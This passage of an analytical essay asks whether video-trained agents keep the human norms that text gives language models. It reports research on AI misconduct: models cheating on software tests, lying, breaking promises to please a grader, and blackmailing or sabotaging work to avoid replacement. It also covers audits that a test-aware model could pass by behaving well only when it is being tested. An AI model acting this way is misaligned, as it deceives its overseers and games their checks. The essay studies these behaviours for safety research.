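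1. Give a few claims random labels, true or false.
2. Propose a label for another claim, or a new label for an old one.
3. Fix any contradictions, such as two labels that make each of two actions better than the other.
4. Score the whole set by how well the base model can predict each label from all the others. Keep the change if the score rises, and occasionally even if it falls, so that the search doesn't get stuck.
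5. Repeat until the claims have labels.

If the model has a coherent concept of wrongness, labels that follow this concept should predict one another better than random labels do. Alizadeh and colleagues then compared the labels with human judgements.

On 2,024 everyday moral claims, all four base models reached at least 81% accuracy, more than their chat versions did when asked directly. The smallest Llama model had done barely better than chance before the search. On commonsense cases in ETHICS, a benchmark that separates kinds of moral reasoning, that model's accuracy rose from 65% to 86%, and Mistral-7B's rose from 67% to 96%. Accuracy improved much less on utilitarian comparisons, which ask which of two outcomes is more pleasant, and two of the models reached only 60%.

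This is good evidence that text supplies norms as well as concepts. It is also a warning for anyone testing video models, because a simple test can miss moral knowledge that a better method finds in a base model. Some of the accuracy may be memorization, because the longer commonsense cases in ETHICS came from a Reddit forum where users judge one another's conduct, and a model trained on the web may have seen the verdicts. English-speaking annotators in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote the shorter cases, so high accuracy means agreement with people like them. The test also doesn't measure dispositions, since a model can label lying as wrong and still lie.

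### Counting the bits

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that nearly everything a language model does competently comes from imitating people. He illustrates this with made-up probabilities that a model will produce a difficult proof: 10⁻⁵⁰ with random weights, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human or AI feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

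One can express these steps in *bits*, where each bit is a doubling of the probability:

- pretraining: log₂(0.001 / 10⁻⁵⁰) ≈ 156 bits
- everything afterwards: log₂(0.3 / 0.001) ≈ 8 bits

By this count, pretraining does about 95% of the selecting, somewhat below the 99% that Byrnes suggests as a rule of thumb. A system that started from random weights and learned only from reward would need about 10⁵⁰ attempts to produce the proof once, and until then it would have nothing to reinforce. In practice, it would first need partial rewards or easier problems to learn from. Post-training can work quickly on language models because pretraining has already made good answers reasonably likely.

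But the number of bits depends mostly on the length of the answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a random network has a chance of about 10⁻⁵⁰ of producing any particular string of ten tokens. Ten tokens is very short for a difficult proof. For a proof of a thousand tokens, the same calculation attributes about 16,600 bits to pretraining and still 8 to post-training. Pretraining's share rises to 99.95%, although the model's values are the same. Most of those bits account for spelling, grammar and mathematical notation.

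A small number of bits can have a large effect. Eight bits are enough to raise the odds of a character from one in 300 to about even, and the one piece of insecure code that turned the invented assistant into a probable saboteur carried about nine. Post-training can therefore determine whether the proof's author is honest, even if it supplies only a small fraction of the total bits. Counting bits shows where a model's competence comes from, but is a poor guide to the source of its character.

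Byrnes also points out that reinforcement learning appears to change the weights less than pretraining does. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) gives some evidence that the changes are simple. Across eight models, one dominant direction of change in the weights recovered more than 99% of the improvement in reasoning. But a simple change can still have large effects, as with the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o.

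### Ruthlessness and reward

Byrnes thinks present chat models are fairly trustworthy because of the text prior, and that reinforcement learning erodes this prior. He sorts a pretrained model's behaviour into lasting niceness, niceness that ends when betrayal becomes worthwhile, and incoherent or grumpy behaviour. Internet text makes lasting niceness more likely than the treacherous kind, because people who write kindly are rarely planning to betray someone. Training on human ratings removes most of the incoherent and grumpy behaviour. But raters can't tell the two kinds of niceness apart, so both earn the same reward and, as in the formula above, their relative odds stay the same.

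Reinforcement learning with checkable answers rewards any method that passes the check. Byrnes argues that wherever lying or cheating helps, training rewards treacherous behaviour and makes it more common, so developers gain competence at the expense of trustworthiness. Better checks could reduce this loss of trustworthiness, but he doubts that they can eliminate it, because almost any task becomes easier for a system that secretly gathers resources and copies itself. His evidence about existing models is thin and consists mainly of reports from heavy users that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier ones.

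Leike had much the same worry in 2025. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he recalls that the first models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning behaved badly. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on software tests and o3 lied often, and he wrote a worried memo to colleagues at Anthropic. By January 2026 he thought the memo "didn't age well", and he was more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been.

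Leike's main evidence is automated auditing, in which one AI tries to provoke bad behaviour from a model and another judges the result. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models from May, and Opus 4.5 was better still in November. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5. To stop models from blackmailing people or sabotaging their work to avoid being replaced, Anthropic added some written examples, training prompts and synthetic data for the reward model. Leike reports that the rate of such behaviour fell to essentially zero from Sonnet 4.5 on.

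One weakness of these audits is that a model may behave well because it recognises a test. Leike thinks this explains only a small part of the improvement. When Anthropic removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 more aware of tests, the model became less test-aware and better behaved. He is less sure about other companies' models. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly describes more capable models as better aligned, but not by enough to keep up with the higher stakes.

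Leike and Byrnes can both be right, because Byrnes describes a pressure from task rewards and Leike describes the result after a company has pushed back against it, if that effort has worked so far. Rewards can also target good conduct directly. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained models on realistic situations in health, science and education that call for traits such as truthfulness and fairness, to study whether the effects spread to other situations.

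How much of the text prior survives later training may depend on the kind of task. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that small amounts of reinforcement learning mostly bring out a persona the base model already has, and that this is still largely the situation. He worries more about training on long real-world projects, such as running a business, where doing well involves gaining money and influence. In early 2024 he put the chance of a catastrophic problem at 20–25% from such training and 5–10% from pretraining alone, and he has since cut the pretraining estimate to 1–5%. These estimates are judgements, but they support the view that pretraining is the safer stage.

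### Pleasing the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides the best direct evidence on erosion. It examines whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to do what its *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers, will reward, even when the people responsible for the model want something else. Ordinary tests can't show this, because a good grader usually rewards what people want.

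Researchers took snapshots from a training run of o3 that had developed its capabilities without any safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. They trained the other on documents with those preferences reversed. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

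With a late snapshot, the copy whose documents described a grader that rewards task completion broke the promise 87% of the time, close to the rate before it had seen any documents. The copy whose documents described a grader that rewards honesty broke it 9% of the time. With an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap between the copies grew from 16 points early in the run to 78 points late in it. Across 14 coding tests with harmless differences of style, sensitivity to the grader also rose during training, while the pull between users and leaders changed little.

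A model that keeps its promise nine times out of ten when honesty is rewarded still has the concept of a promise, and probably the norm against breaking one. Reinforcement learning seems to have left both in place and changed when the model acts on them. If this is typical, later training weakens the dispositions in the text prior before it weakens the concepts and norms.

The o3 result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This was a course project on one model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but the effect may depend on how much reinforcement learning a model has had and what kind.

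Reward-seeking in this sense also requires some representation of the grader. A robot that had never encountered writing about AI training might lack one, and would then not have this failure. It could still learn to exploit a badly designed reward without representing whatever assigns it.

### Why traits spread

Training can spread a trait that no one meant to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Leaving out changes that arise for reasons other than selection, it reads

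Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z measures how far an answer has some trait, w is the relative weight that training gives the answer, and a bar marks an average. A trait spreads if answers that have it tend to gain weight, whatever the reason.

In an invented example, a model cheats on 10% of its coding tasks. Cheating passes the automatic check 80% of the time, and honest work passes 40% of the time. If training weights each answer by its chance of passing, the share of cheating rises to 18% after one round and 64% after four. Cheating spreads because it passes more often, even though the check doesn't reward cheating itself. When Soubki and colleagues applied their version of the equation to language models in training, its estimates closely matched the actual changes in the traits.

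The equation also shows that selection cannot spread a trait that no answer has, because the covariance is zero. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group behind *Alignment Pretraining*, describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which a behaviour that is common at the start has an advantage because training has more chances to reinforce it. A model with a text prior starts out with many examples of considerate behaviour for training to select. An agent without one has to discover such behaviour by chance first, though the same is true of elaborate deception.

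In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, however, enough variety in the training tasks can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare. Developers want variety because it makes agents more generally useful, so if the toy model is right, the pressure toward reward-seeking is likely to grow. Most arguments about such pressures are still qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more common, so researchers can test these arguments against each other.

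### The most a text-light agent could lose

No one has run these tests on a text-light agent, and it couldn't read most of them. But we can use the figures from Tice and colleagues to roughly estimate the most it could lose. Their best model chose the bad option 9% of the time. An agent with no leanings either way would choose it half the time, 41 points more often. The agent Byrnes fears would choose it almost whenever it could get away with it, because the bad option serves nearly any goal. That is about 90 points more often than the best text model, even if the agent hid this on a test. At most, then, a text-light agent would lose almost all the good conduct that text can give.

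The loss is probably smaller. Most of the best model's score came from documents written for the purpose, and the model trained on ordinary web text did only five points better than chance before post-training. Heavy reinforcement learning may also remove much of the advantage. The late o3 snapshot started with a full text prior, but it still broke its promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task. An agent with no text prior could have done at most 13 points worse. But that run had no safety training, and Leike's audits suggest that safety training can preserve much more of the advantage.

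Developers would more certainly lose an easy way to correct an agent trained on little text. Anthropic nearly eliminated one kind of misconduct with a modest set of examples, prompts and synthetic data, and Tice and colleagues got most of their improvement from documents added at the very end of pretraining. Both methods work because the network already connects words such as "honest" with ways of behaving. Without that connection, developers would have to teach the same behavior through demonstrations or rewards, or add language back into the training.

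## Copying people versus predicting them

An agent can learn about people from demonstrations, rewards and added language, but whether it behaves like them depends on how its program turns predictions into actions. An *imitator* predicts what a person would do and does that. A *planner* uses its predictions, including those about how people would react, to find the action that scores best.

### The two algorithms

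An imitator learns from records of what people did in various situations. To act, it goes through three steps:

1. Observe the situation x.
2. Compute p(a | x), the learned probability that a person in x would take action a, for each possible action.
3. Draw one action at random with those probabilities and carry it out.

A planner learns from records of what followed what. It also needs an objective, which someone has to supply:

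1. Observe the situation x.
2. For each candidate action a, predict the results s that could follow and their probabilities, p(s | x, a).
3. Score each result with a reward r(s) and average the scores, weighted by probability.
4. Carry out the action with the highest average.

In symbols:

imitator: a ~ p(a | x)

planner: a = argmax_a Σ_s p(s | x, a) r(s)

The imitator's formula contains no reward, but people's values still influence what the imitator does, because they influenced what the people in the records did. In the planner's formula, people appear inside p(s | x, a), along with doors, traffic and the weather. Their values affect the planner's choice only if the reward depends on those values, or if people's reactions change something else that the reward depends on.

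Suppose a delivery robot goes through a door with someone behind it, and its model predicts that 90% of people would hold the door. An imitator would hold it 90% of the time. A planner rewarded for speed would choose the action with the shorter expected delay, so the 90% wouldn't directly affect its choice. Holding the door takes two seconds, while letting it close might lead to an argument that delays the robot by 30 seconds. If the model predicts a 5% chance of an argument, letting the door close adds an average delay of 1.5 seconds, so the robot lets it close. At 10%, the average delay is three seconds, so the robot holds the door.

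Now suppose the person behind is on crutches. Almost everyone holds the door in this case, so the imitator almost always does too. The planner would have to wait eight seconds to hold it. Even if the chance of an argument rises to 20%, letting go has an expected delay of only six seconds. The planner therefore lets the door close, although someone on crutches especially needs it held. Its model may accurately predict that onlookers will disapprove. In terms of the value prior, the planner has the norm but lacks the disposition to follow it.

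Imitators also have faults. The imitating robot lets the door close on one person in ten, and if the people in its records hold doors less often for some groups, the robot will too. A planner whose reward included the comfort of the person behind might hold the door every time. The imitator would also hold it every time if its program always chose the most likely action instead of drawing one at random.

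### The goal picture in V-JEPA 2-AC

V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot planner that Assran and colleagues built on their video encoder, shows where the objective enters a real system. Its predictor P takes the code z of the current camera frame, the position s of the arm and a proposed sequence of movements a. It outputs the code of the frame that should result. The planner looks for the movements that minimise

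‖P(a; s, z) − z_goal‖₁

where z_goal is the code of the picture that the operator supplies. The reward is this distance with a minus sign in front.

To find a good movement, the program draws 800 candidates from a bell curve, predicts the result of each, keeps those whose predicted results are closest to the goal, and fits a new bell curve to them. After ten rounds, which take about 16 seconds, the arm makes the chosen movement, which is at most about 13 centimetres long. The camera then takes a new frame and the search starts again.

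The predictor was trained without the goal picture, on video of people operating a robot arm remotely. The video had no labels for what they were trying to do or whether they succeeded. A clip of someone fumbling a cup teaches the predictor what follows from a bad grip, whereas an imitator trained on the same clip would learn to fumble.

Assran and colleagues compared their planner with an imitator called Octo. Octo's developers had pretrained it on more than a million robot recordings, and Assran and colleagues trained it further to copy the operators' movements in the same robot dataset. To give Octo goals, they treated a frame up to 20 steps later in each clip as what the operator had been aiming for. Both systems always moved the arm to a given point. But the planner picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, compared with 15% for Octo, and did the same with a box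 in 65%, compared with 10%. The two systems differ in more than how they choose actions, so planning may not explain the whole gap. Still, results like these give developers a reason to prefer planners.

The formula also shows how matching the goal picture could harm a bystander. Suppose someone's hand is resting on the table, and the goal picture shows no hand. If the hand stays put, it adds about the same distance whatever the arm does, so it hardly affects which action the robot chooses. But if the predictor predicted that a shove would move the hand out of view, the predicted frame would be closer to the goal, and shoving the hand could score better than going around it. No one has reported a robot doing this, and V-JEPA 2-AC may not predict hands well enough for this to happen.

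The video encoder supports some predictions about people. Assran and colleagues trained a small network on top of it to predict what a cook would do one second later. The network's top five predictions included the right action about 40% of the time. In one clip, it correctly ranked washing the sink as the cook's most likely next action. A planner could use that prediction to keep the arm away from the sink, but the prediction itself would not lead the arm to start washing.

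### Ahmed in the queue

A text predictor does have a link between predicting and doing. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes says that pretraining "magically transmutes observations into behavior". Training that makes a language model expect the letter "a" in some context also makes it write "a" there.

Byrnes argues that brains don't work this way. When you listen to a friend, your brain predicts sounds, but to speak it has to send commands to your larynx, and there is no simple way to translate one into the other. People do copy each other, but only because they want to. You are more likely to take up skateboarding if someone you admire does it, and less likely if someone you despise does.

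Byrnes asks us to imagine having no social drives and watching a man called Ahmed stand in a queue. We would learn that Ahmed wants ice cream, that he gets it after a few minutes and that nobody minds. None of this would make us want to join the queue unless we already wanted ice cream, just as watching water go over a cliff doesn't make anyone want to jump off. Understanding Ahmed's thoughts wouldn't change this, since hunters and soldiers also think about the minds of those they are about to kill. Most people would also feel something on seeing Ahmed, such as pity or a wish to fit in. Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives, which a planner would have only if someone built them in.

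A planner trained on a million hours of video could therefore learn that people queue and resent anyone who pushes in, and still push in whenever the benefit outweighed the resentment. Byrnes thinks people often miss this and expect an agent that benefits from following norms in 95% of situations to follow them in the other 5% too. That is reasonable to expect of an imitator, because most people do follow norms even when breaking them would benefit them. A planner works out the best action afresh each time, so it has no such habit. The argument is weaker for a policy trained by reward, which might keep queueing out of habit in the other 5%, at least until further training changed that.

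When a language model that copies people acts kindly in a test, that is some evidence that its kindness will last, as Byrnes's argument about internet text suggests. Kindness from a planner is much weaker evidence of how it will act later, because a planner will act kindly under any objective that kindness serves at the moment.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes extends this into a general argument about very capable AI. Random actions almost never achieve anything difficult, so something must explain why an agent is competent. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice: the agent copies skilled people, or it searches for actions that achieve its objective. He argues that an agent that searches will pursue even harmless-sounding objectives ruthlessly. For example, "it's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying", and an agent meant to make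 someone happy might drug them.

### Video that copies and text that plans

What Byrnes describes can happen in any system whose predictions have the same form as its actions, and a system trained on video can be built that way. It therefore doesn't follow that text is safe and video is dangerous.

One way to turn predicted video into action is to use an *inverse dynamics model*, which infers what action produced the change between two video frames. A video generator receives the robot's current view and predicts the next second of video, which might show a person holding a door. The inverse dynamics model works out which movements would produce those frames, and the robot's motors make them. *From Video to Action*, by the robotics company 1X, describes a policy that derives a robot's actions from generated video in this way. If the video shows what a person would do, the robot imitates people,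 at least as far as its body allows.

Copying people is easier on a computer, where human actions consist of key presses and mouse movements that a program can also produce. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes a system called FDM-1, which learned in three stages:

1. The company trained an inverse dynamics model on 40,000 hours of screen recordings that contractors had labelled with their actions. If a K appears on the screen, for example, someone probably pressed K. Copying leaves no visible trace until the user pastes, so the model has to look at later frames too.
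2. That model labelled a collection of 11 million hours of screen video.
3. A second network learned to predict the next key press or mouse movement from the earlier frames and actions.

FDM-1 predicts an action and then carries it out. The company calls the second network a "forward dynamics model", but it predicts actions, which makes it a policy. Its training included about 1.25 trillion tokens of transcripts, although it did not start from a language model. According to gmagazine, Induction Labs' Photon-1 went further and learned from 18 years' worth of screen recordings with no action labels.

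FDM-1 can model a gear in design software, and it can steer a car with the arrow keys after less than an hour of extra driving data. The published tests don't show whether it has also learned people's manners. The automatic labels may make manners harder to learn. FDM-1 learned mouse control better from those labels than from the contractors' smaller set, but it learned typing more slowly, and people at a computer make most of their promises and apologies by typing.

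In the short story *vlvm*, all chatbots work by predicting video. Engineers show the model a monitor with half a sentence on it, and it predicts the next frame, in which a person has typed another letter. Software reads the letter, adds it to the picture of the monitor and repeats the process. The model keeps behaving like a human because its training videos are all from a human point of view. The engineers fix this by changing the decor of the room in the video. In a dark room with a plain desktop and a shelf that includes *An Introduction to Decision Theory*, the person in the video reliably acts like a digital assistant. A banner stating that the occupant is not real accounts for only 22.3% of the effect.

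The story is a joke, but it applies the persona account to video quite faithfully. A video predictor could learn many characters, and the furniture could determine which one it predicts, much as a prompt does. The system would then act as the character does, because both can press keys.

A planner can use a text model just as well. *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) argues that language models are a special case of world models. In a comment under *Foom & Doom 2*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt writes that if developers return to planners like MuZero, which learned to play games by searching inside its own world model, they will probably use language models as a component.

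A sales program could have a language model write 100 emails to a customer and predict the reply to each. The program would then send the email with the highest predicted sales. The model's knowledge of loneliness and trust would help the program find the email most likely to persuade that customer to buy. If 1% of the emails the model writes are dishonest, the chance that at least one of the 100 drafts is dishonest is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With 1,000 drafts, it is almost certain. If a dishonest draft has the highest predicted sales, the program will send it, even though 99% of what the model writes is honest.

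| | Acts by copying people | Acts by planning |
|---|---|---|
| Learned mainly from text | A language model before post-training | The sales program |
| Learned mainly from video | FDM-1 | V-JEPA 2-AC |

### The case that copying is safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced AI trained purely to imitate people would very likely not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they did. An AI that did both would be imitating people very badly, which a highly capable imitator should not do. They contrast imitators with long-term planning agents, which developers train to be as competent as possible. They want regulators to restrict those agents without putting the same burden on imitators.

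Most of their paper answers arguments that something inside an imitator could take over. Yudkowsky, for example, points out that a system able to simulate people making plans must itself be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter reply that a plan inside a prediction has no effect until something carries it out. If the network works out which emails someone would send to get computers built, the result is some numbers in memory, and no one has sent an email. The simulated planning also only needs to be as good as human planning, which is often a bit lazy.

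Another argument is that the network could contain a hidden agent that imitates people during training, so that training doesn't change it, and pursues its own goals later. Cohen and Hutter argue that during training, this agent's only useful job would be to approve the output of whatever part does the imitating. "A rock could do that", they write, so training should replace the agent with something simpler or use its circuitry for something more useful. They admit that their argument depends on the network's design and is not conclusive.

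*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022), an earlier paper by Cohen, Hutter and a colleague, studies a cautious imitator that can ask the person it is copying for help. The paper proves that if an event would have been unlikely with the person acting the whole time, there is a limit on how likely the imitator can make it. The imitator also needs to ask for help less and less often. The guarantee only compares the imitator with the person, so it offers little protection if the person is dangerous.

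The weakest part of the argument is the claim about total control. In a discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, Matthew Barnett objects that no one has ever controlled humanity because no one has been able to, so the lack of examples isn't evidence of who would want to. He expects that at least 10% of people would take ten trillion dollars without broad consent if they could get away with it. He still thinks imitators are probably safe, because he doubts that copying people will make them enormously powerful. Another commenter replies that people want power partly for praise, and that extinction would leave no one to give it.

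Barnett's objection seriously weakens the claim about control, but it does much less to weaken the claim that few people would accept extinction. Even so, a good imitation of humanity would include fraud, bullying and, occasionally, coups. An imitator that does something seriously harmful once in 10,000 decisions would do so about 100 times in a million, and a widely used system makes far more decisions than any person.

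### Predicting someone is harder than being them

Yudkowsky also objects to calling these systems imitators. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he points out that predicting what someone writes can take more intelligence than writing it. Someone can easily multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes, but a network given only the product would have to factorise it to predict the primes. A predictor also has to work out which mistakes people will make, though people make them without trying. He compares it to an actress who can reproduce your errors accurately without being as error-prone as you are. Because predicting people is a different and harder task than being human, he thinks it would be surprising if the network ended up thinking as people do.

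In a footnote to *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes answers that he thinks Yudkowsky has in mind the human kind of prediction, where we expect something and then separately decide what to do about it. A language model fresh from pretraining has no such separate decision to make, unlike an actress, who has her own life and reasons for taking the part. Byrnes adds that trained language models still don't behave just like people, because post-training changes them and they can respond to unfamiliar situations in ways no human would.

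Yudkowsky shows that training on prediction keeps rewarding ability beyond the human level, and that the network may produce human-like output in very unhuman ways. This should make us less confident about what it does in situations far from its training data. But as one commenter noted, a system trained to predict may still be an imitator. Yudkowsky's argument also gives no reason why the network would have an aim of its own that conflicts with the part it plays. Byrnes's answer is therefore better on motives, as long as the system acts only by carrying out its predictions.

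### Mixing the two

Few useful systems stay pure imitators for long. Developers of chat models, for example, already add a good deal of reinforcement learning. Byrnes expects developers to move further toward search because he thinks copying people can't take an AI far beyond what people already know. A commenter replied that a perfect imitation of people would include how they invent things.

The post-training formula from the previous section, which multiplies the pretrained model's probabilities by exp(βr), describes a mixture of copying and planning. Suppose the door-holding robot gets one point for each second it saves, and letting the door close saves two seconds with no risk of an argument. At β = 0, the robot only imitates people and holds the door 90% of the time. With the same information about people, it holds the door 55% of the time at β = 1, 14% at β = 2, and about 2% at β =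 3.

The penalty for drifting from the pretrained model is meant to keep β low enough to preserve human-like behavior. But *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a penalty becomes unreliable for an advanced agent when the pretrained model only predicts what a trusted person would do.

The formula suggests one reason. The penalty protects against an action only to the extent that the predictor gives that action a low probability. If the predictor gives a bad action a one-in-a-trillion chance, the action needs an advantage in βr of about 28 to become as likely as all other actions combined. If the predictor gives it a 1% chance, an advantage of 4.6 is enough. A good predictor can give bad actions very low probabilities in familiar situations, but in unfamiliar ones it has to spread probability over many possibilities. Robots will face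 some situations that no human has been in, such as a toddler pulling on their charging cable, so no video can show what a person did in them.

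## What video models represent about people's goals

If a robot's video model represented what the people around it were trying to do, the robot could behave sensibly even in a situation that no one has filmed. People's goals are among the concepts in the value prior, and a model that learned them from video would not need anyone to describe them in words.

Prediction gives a model some reason to learn them. Suppose someone lifts a cup and will either fill it or wash it, and the two are equally likely. That is 1 bit of uncertainty. A model that infers the person's goal with 90% accuracy reduces it to

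−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

The inference also lowers V-JEPA's loss, which measures distances instead of bits. It reduces the average error from half to a tenth of the distance between the code for filling the cup and the code for washing it.

### Why the pressure is weak

Training clips are often too short for a model to benefit from representing a person's goal. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) reports that V-JEPA models typically process only three or four seconds of video at a time. If the clip ends before the hand turns toward the tap, representing the goal doesn't help the model predict what the clip shows.

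Even when the clip includes the turn, the goal affects only a small part of the picture. V-JEPA 2 divides a 16-frame clip into 2,048 blocks. If the hand and cup pass through 40 of them, the goal matters for about 2% of what the model might have to predict. Wood grain, shadows and camera shake fill much of the rest, and a video generator has to make all of them look right. In contrast, a language model given the story text "she took the dirty cup to the" has to predict only the next word, which the goal can determine.

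A V-JEPA encoder can leave out details such as wood grain, so information about a person's goal makes up a larger share of what it encodes. In principle, it can also leave out information about the goal, because it produces its own training targets. If the model can't predict where a hand will go, encoding the hand's position less precisely would also lower the loss.

Wang and colleagues encountered the conflict between detail and meaning when they built InternVideo-Next. Adding pixel reconstruction to their training on SigLIP's output lowered accuracy at recognising human actions from 70.7% to 69.8%. A better decoder for turning codes back into pixels raised accuracy to 74.2%, so the conflict depends partly on the decoder's design.

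Even a weak training pressure to represent people's goals can affect a network over a million hours of video, especially once it has learned everything easier. But the network may learn a simpler way to make the same predictions. Dirty cups usually end up in the sink, and a hand that has started moving left usually keeps moving left. A model could reach 90% accuracy using the stains on a cup and the motion of a hand, without representing anything the person wants.

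### How to test for a concept

One way to test a model is to measure its *surprise*, a method that researchers borrowed from studies of infants. They show the model two nearly identical videos, one of which contains something impossible or irrational, and compute how far its prediction was from what happened:

surprise = ‖P(E(past)) − E(future)‖

Here E is the encoder and P the predictor, as before. The model passes if its prediction error is larger for the odd video, so guessing gives 50%. The test needs no labels or further training. But a pass shows only that the two videos differ in some way that affects the prediction error. On one physics test, untrained networks with random weights averaged 58%.

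Researchers can also train a *probe*, a small network that predicts some labelled property from a frozen model's codes. The labels reflect human concepts. For example, people have labelled both scrubbing a pan and rinsing a glass as washing, and the probe may learn this grouping from the labels even if the video model hasn't. A successful probe shows that the codes contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

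The third method checks how well a model's codes predict viewers' brain activity or human ratings of a scene. This usually involves fitting a formula from codes to ratings, so it has the same weakness as a probe. A model can also match the ratings for shallow reasons. Even a perfect model could score only up to a limit, called the *noise ceiling*, because people disagree with one another.

### Objects and movement

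Video models have done best on simple physics. Garrido and colleagues tested the first V-JEPA on three collections of paired videos. In a typical pair, a ball rolls behind a screen, then comes out again in one video and vanishes in the other. The impossible video produced more surprise in 98% of pairs in IntPhys, 66% in GRASP and 62% in InfLevel-lab. These are best-case figures, because the researchers used whatever length of preceding video gave the best score for each model and each physical property.

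VideoMAEv2, a model that predicts pixels, did only slightly better than networks with random weights. So did two multimodal language models from 2024, Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The language models produce only text, so the researchers asked them which video was impossible. Newer language models may do better, but a system trained without text clearly outperformed these two.

V-JEPA mostly succeeded with single objects. In GRASP's test of whether a model recognizes that objects need support, it scored 98.1%, compared with 58.4% for random networks. But it was no better than random networks at detecting impossible collisions or solid objects passing through each other. Garrido and colleagues suggest that interactions between objects may be too rare in the training videos, or that a system may have to handle objects itself to learn how they interact. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require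 More than Visual Data* (2025), an opinion paper, argues that watching may not be enough to learn even intuitive physics.

The choice of video mattered more than the amount. A model trained on just 128 hours of how-to videos scored more than 70% on IntPhys, while one trained only on short clips of single movements, such as throwing something, scored close to chance.

Later V-JEPA models also represent human movement well. Assran and colleagues trained probes on V-JEPA 2 that identified gestures with 97.8% accuracy and types of dive with 90.2%. But a probe can recognise a dive from the shape of the movement alone, whereas a representation of a goal has to account for the different movements a person would make in different circumstances.

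### Shapes that want things

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) presents a test designed around that difference. Simple shapes move around a small maze seen from above. In the test of preferences, one shape, the agent, goes to the same one of two objects eight times, and that object is always in roughly the same place. Then the two objects swap places. An observer who thinks the agent wants the chosen object should expect the agent to go to that object's new location, while an observer who has learned only the movement should expect it to go to the old location.

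The researchers trained a small video predictor on thousands of similar cartoons, all showing normal behaviour, and then measured its surprise.

| Task | What the model should expect | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | The agent seeks the same object after it moves | 47.6% |
| Several agents | One agent's preference doesn't carry over to a newcomer | 50.3% |
| Blocked goal | The agent settles for the other object only if walls surround its favourite | 74% |
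| Efficiency | An agent that has acted efficiently takes a short path | 83.1% |
| Instrumental action | The agent fetches a key only if a barrier blocks its goal | 79.9% |

The higher scores are less impressive than they look. The efficiency figure is an average over two kinds of test. The predictor scored almost perfectly when it only had to predict short paths, but 50.1% when it had to distinguish efficient agents from agents that had been taking pointless detours. So it predicted short paths for all agents, even those it had seen take detours. In the test with the key, it scored 99.7% when there was no barrier, but only 62.9% when there sometimes was one and the agent needed the key. In about 70% of the preference trials, it predicted that the agent would go to the closer object.

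Infants have most of these expectations before their first birthday. But the predictor was trained only on cartoons and was tiny by current standards, so its failure is weak evidence about a model trained on a million hours of film. It does show that a network can learn to predict its training videos well and still represent distance where a person would represent desire. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) describes a more successful approach, but its model was built with the assumption that agents have preferences, so its success isn't evidence that a model can learn this from video.

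Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021), in *AGENT*, compared learned and built-in concepts directly. Their 8,400 animated videos cover preferences, efficient movement, hidden obstacles, and how much effort an agent will spend to get something. One of their two models is a neural network that learns to predict an agent's path. The other assumes that the agent is a planner, which chooses

path = argmax (reward of the object reached − cost of the movement)

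and works backwards to the rewards and costs that would best explain what the agent did.

| | All kinds of trial seen in training | One kind of trial held out | One whole scenario held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned network | 90% | 65% | 71% |
| Built-in planner | 96% | 94% | 94% |

A single human viewer scored 91%. The learned network matched this only on familiar kinds of trial, partly by using shortcuts. In some trials, for example, the agent always avoided the object behind the harder obstacle, so the network could ignore the agent's earlier preferences. In one group of trials, the surprising video showed the agent going straight through a wall. A network trained on the other efficiency trials but not on these ranked the two videos correctly only 5% of the time, apparently because it had learned that straighter paths are better.

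Both models also received the exact position and type of every object, so neither had to work these out from the images. AGENT therefore shows how useful the concept of a goal is to a system that has it, but not whether a system could learn that concept from pixels.

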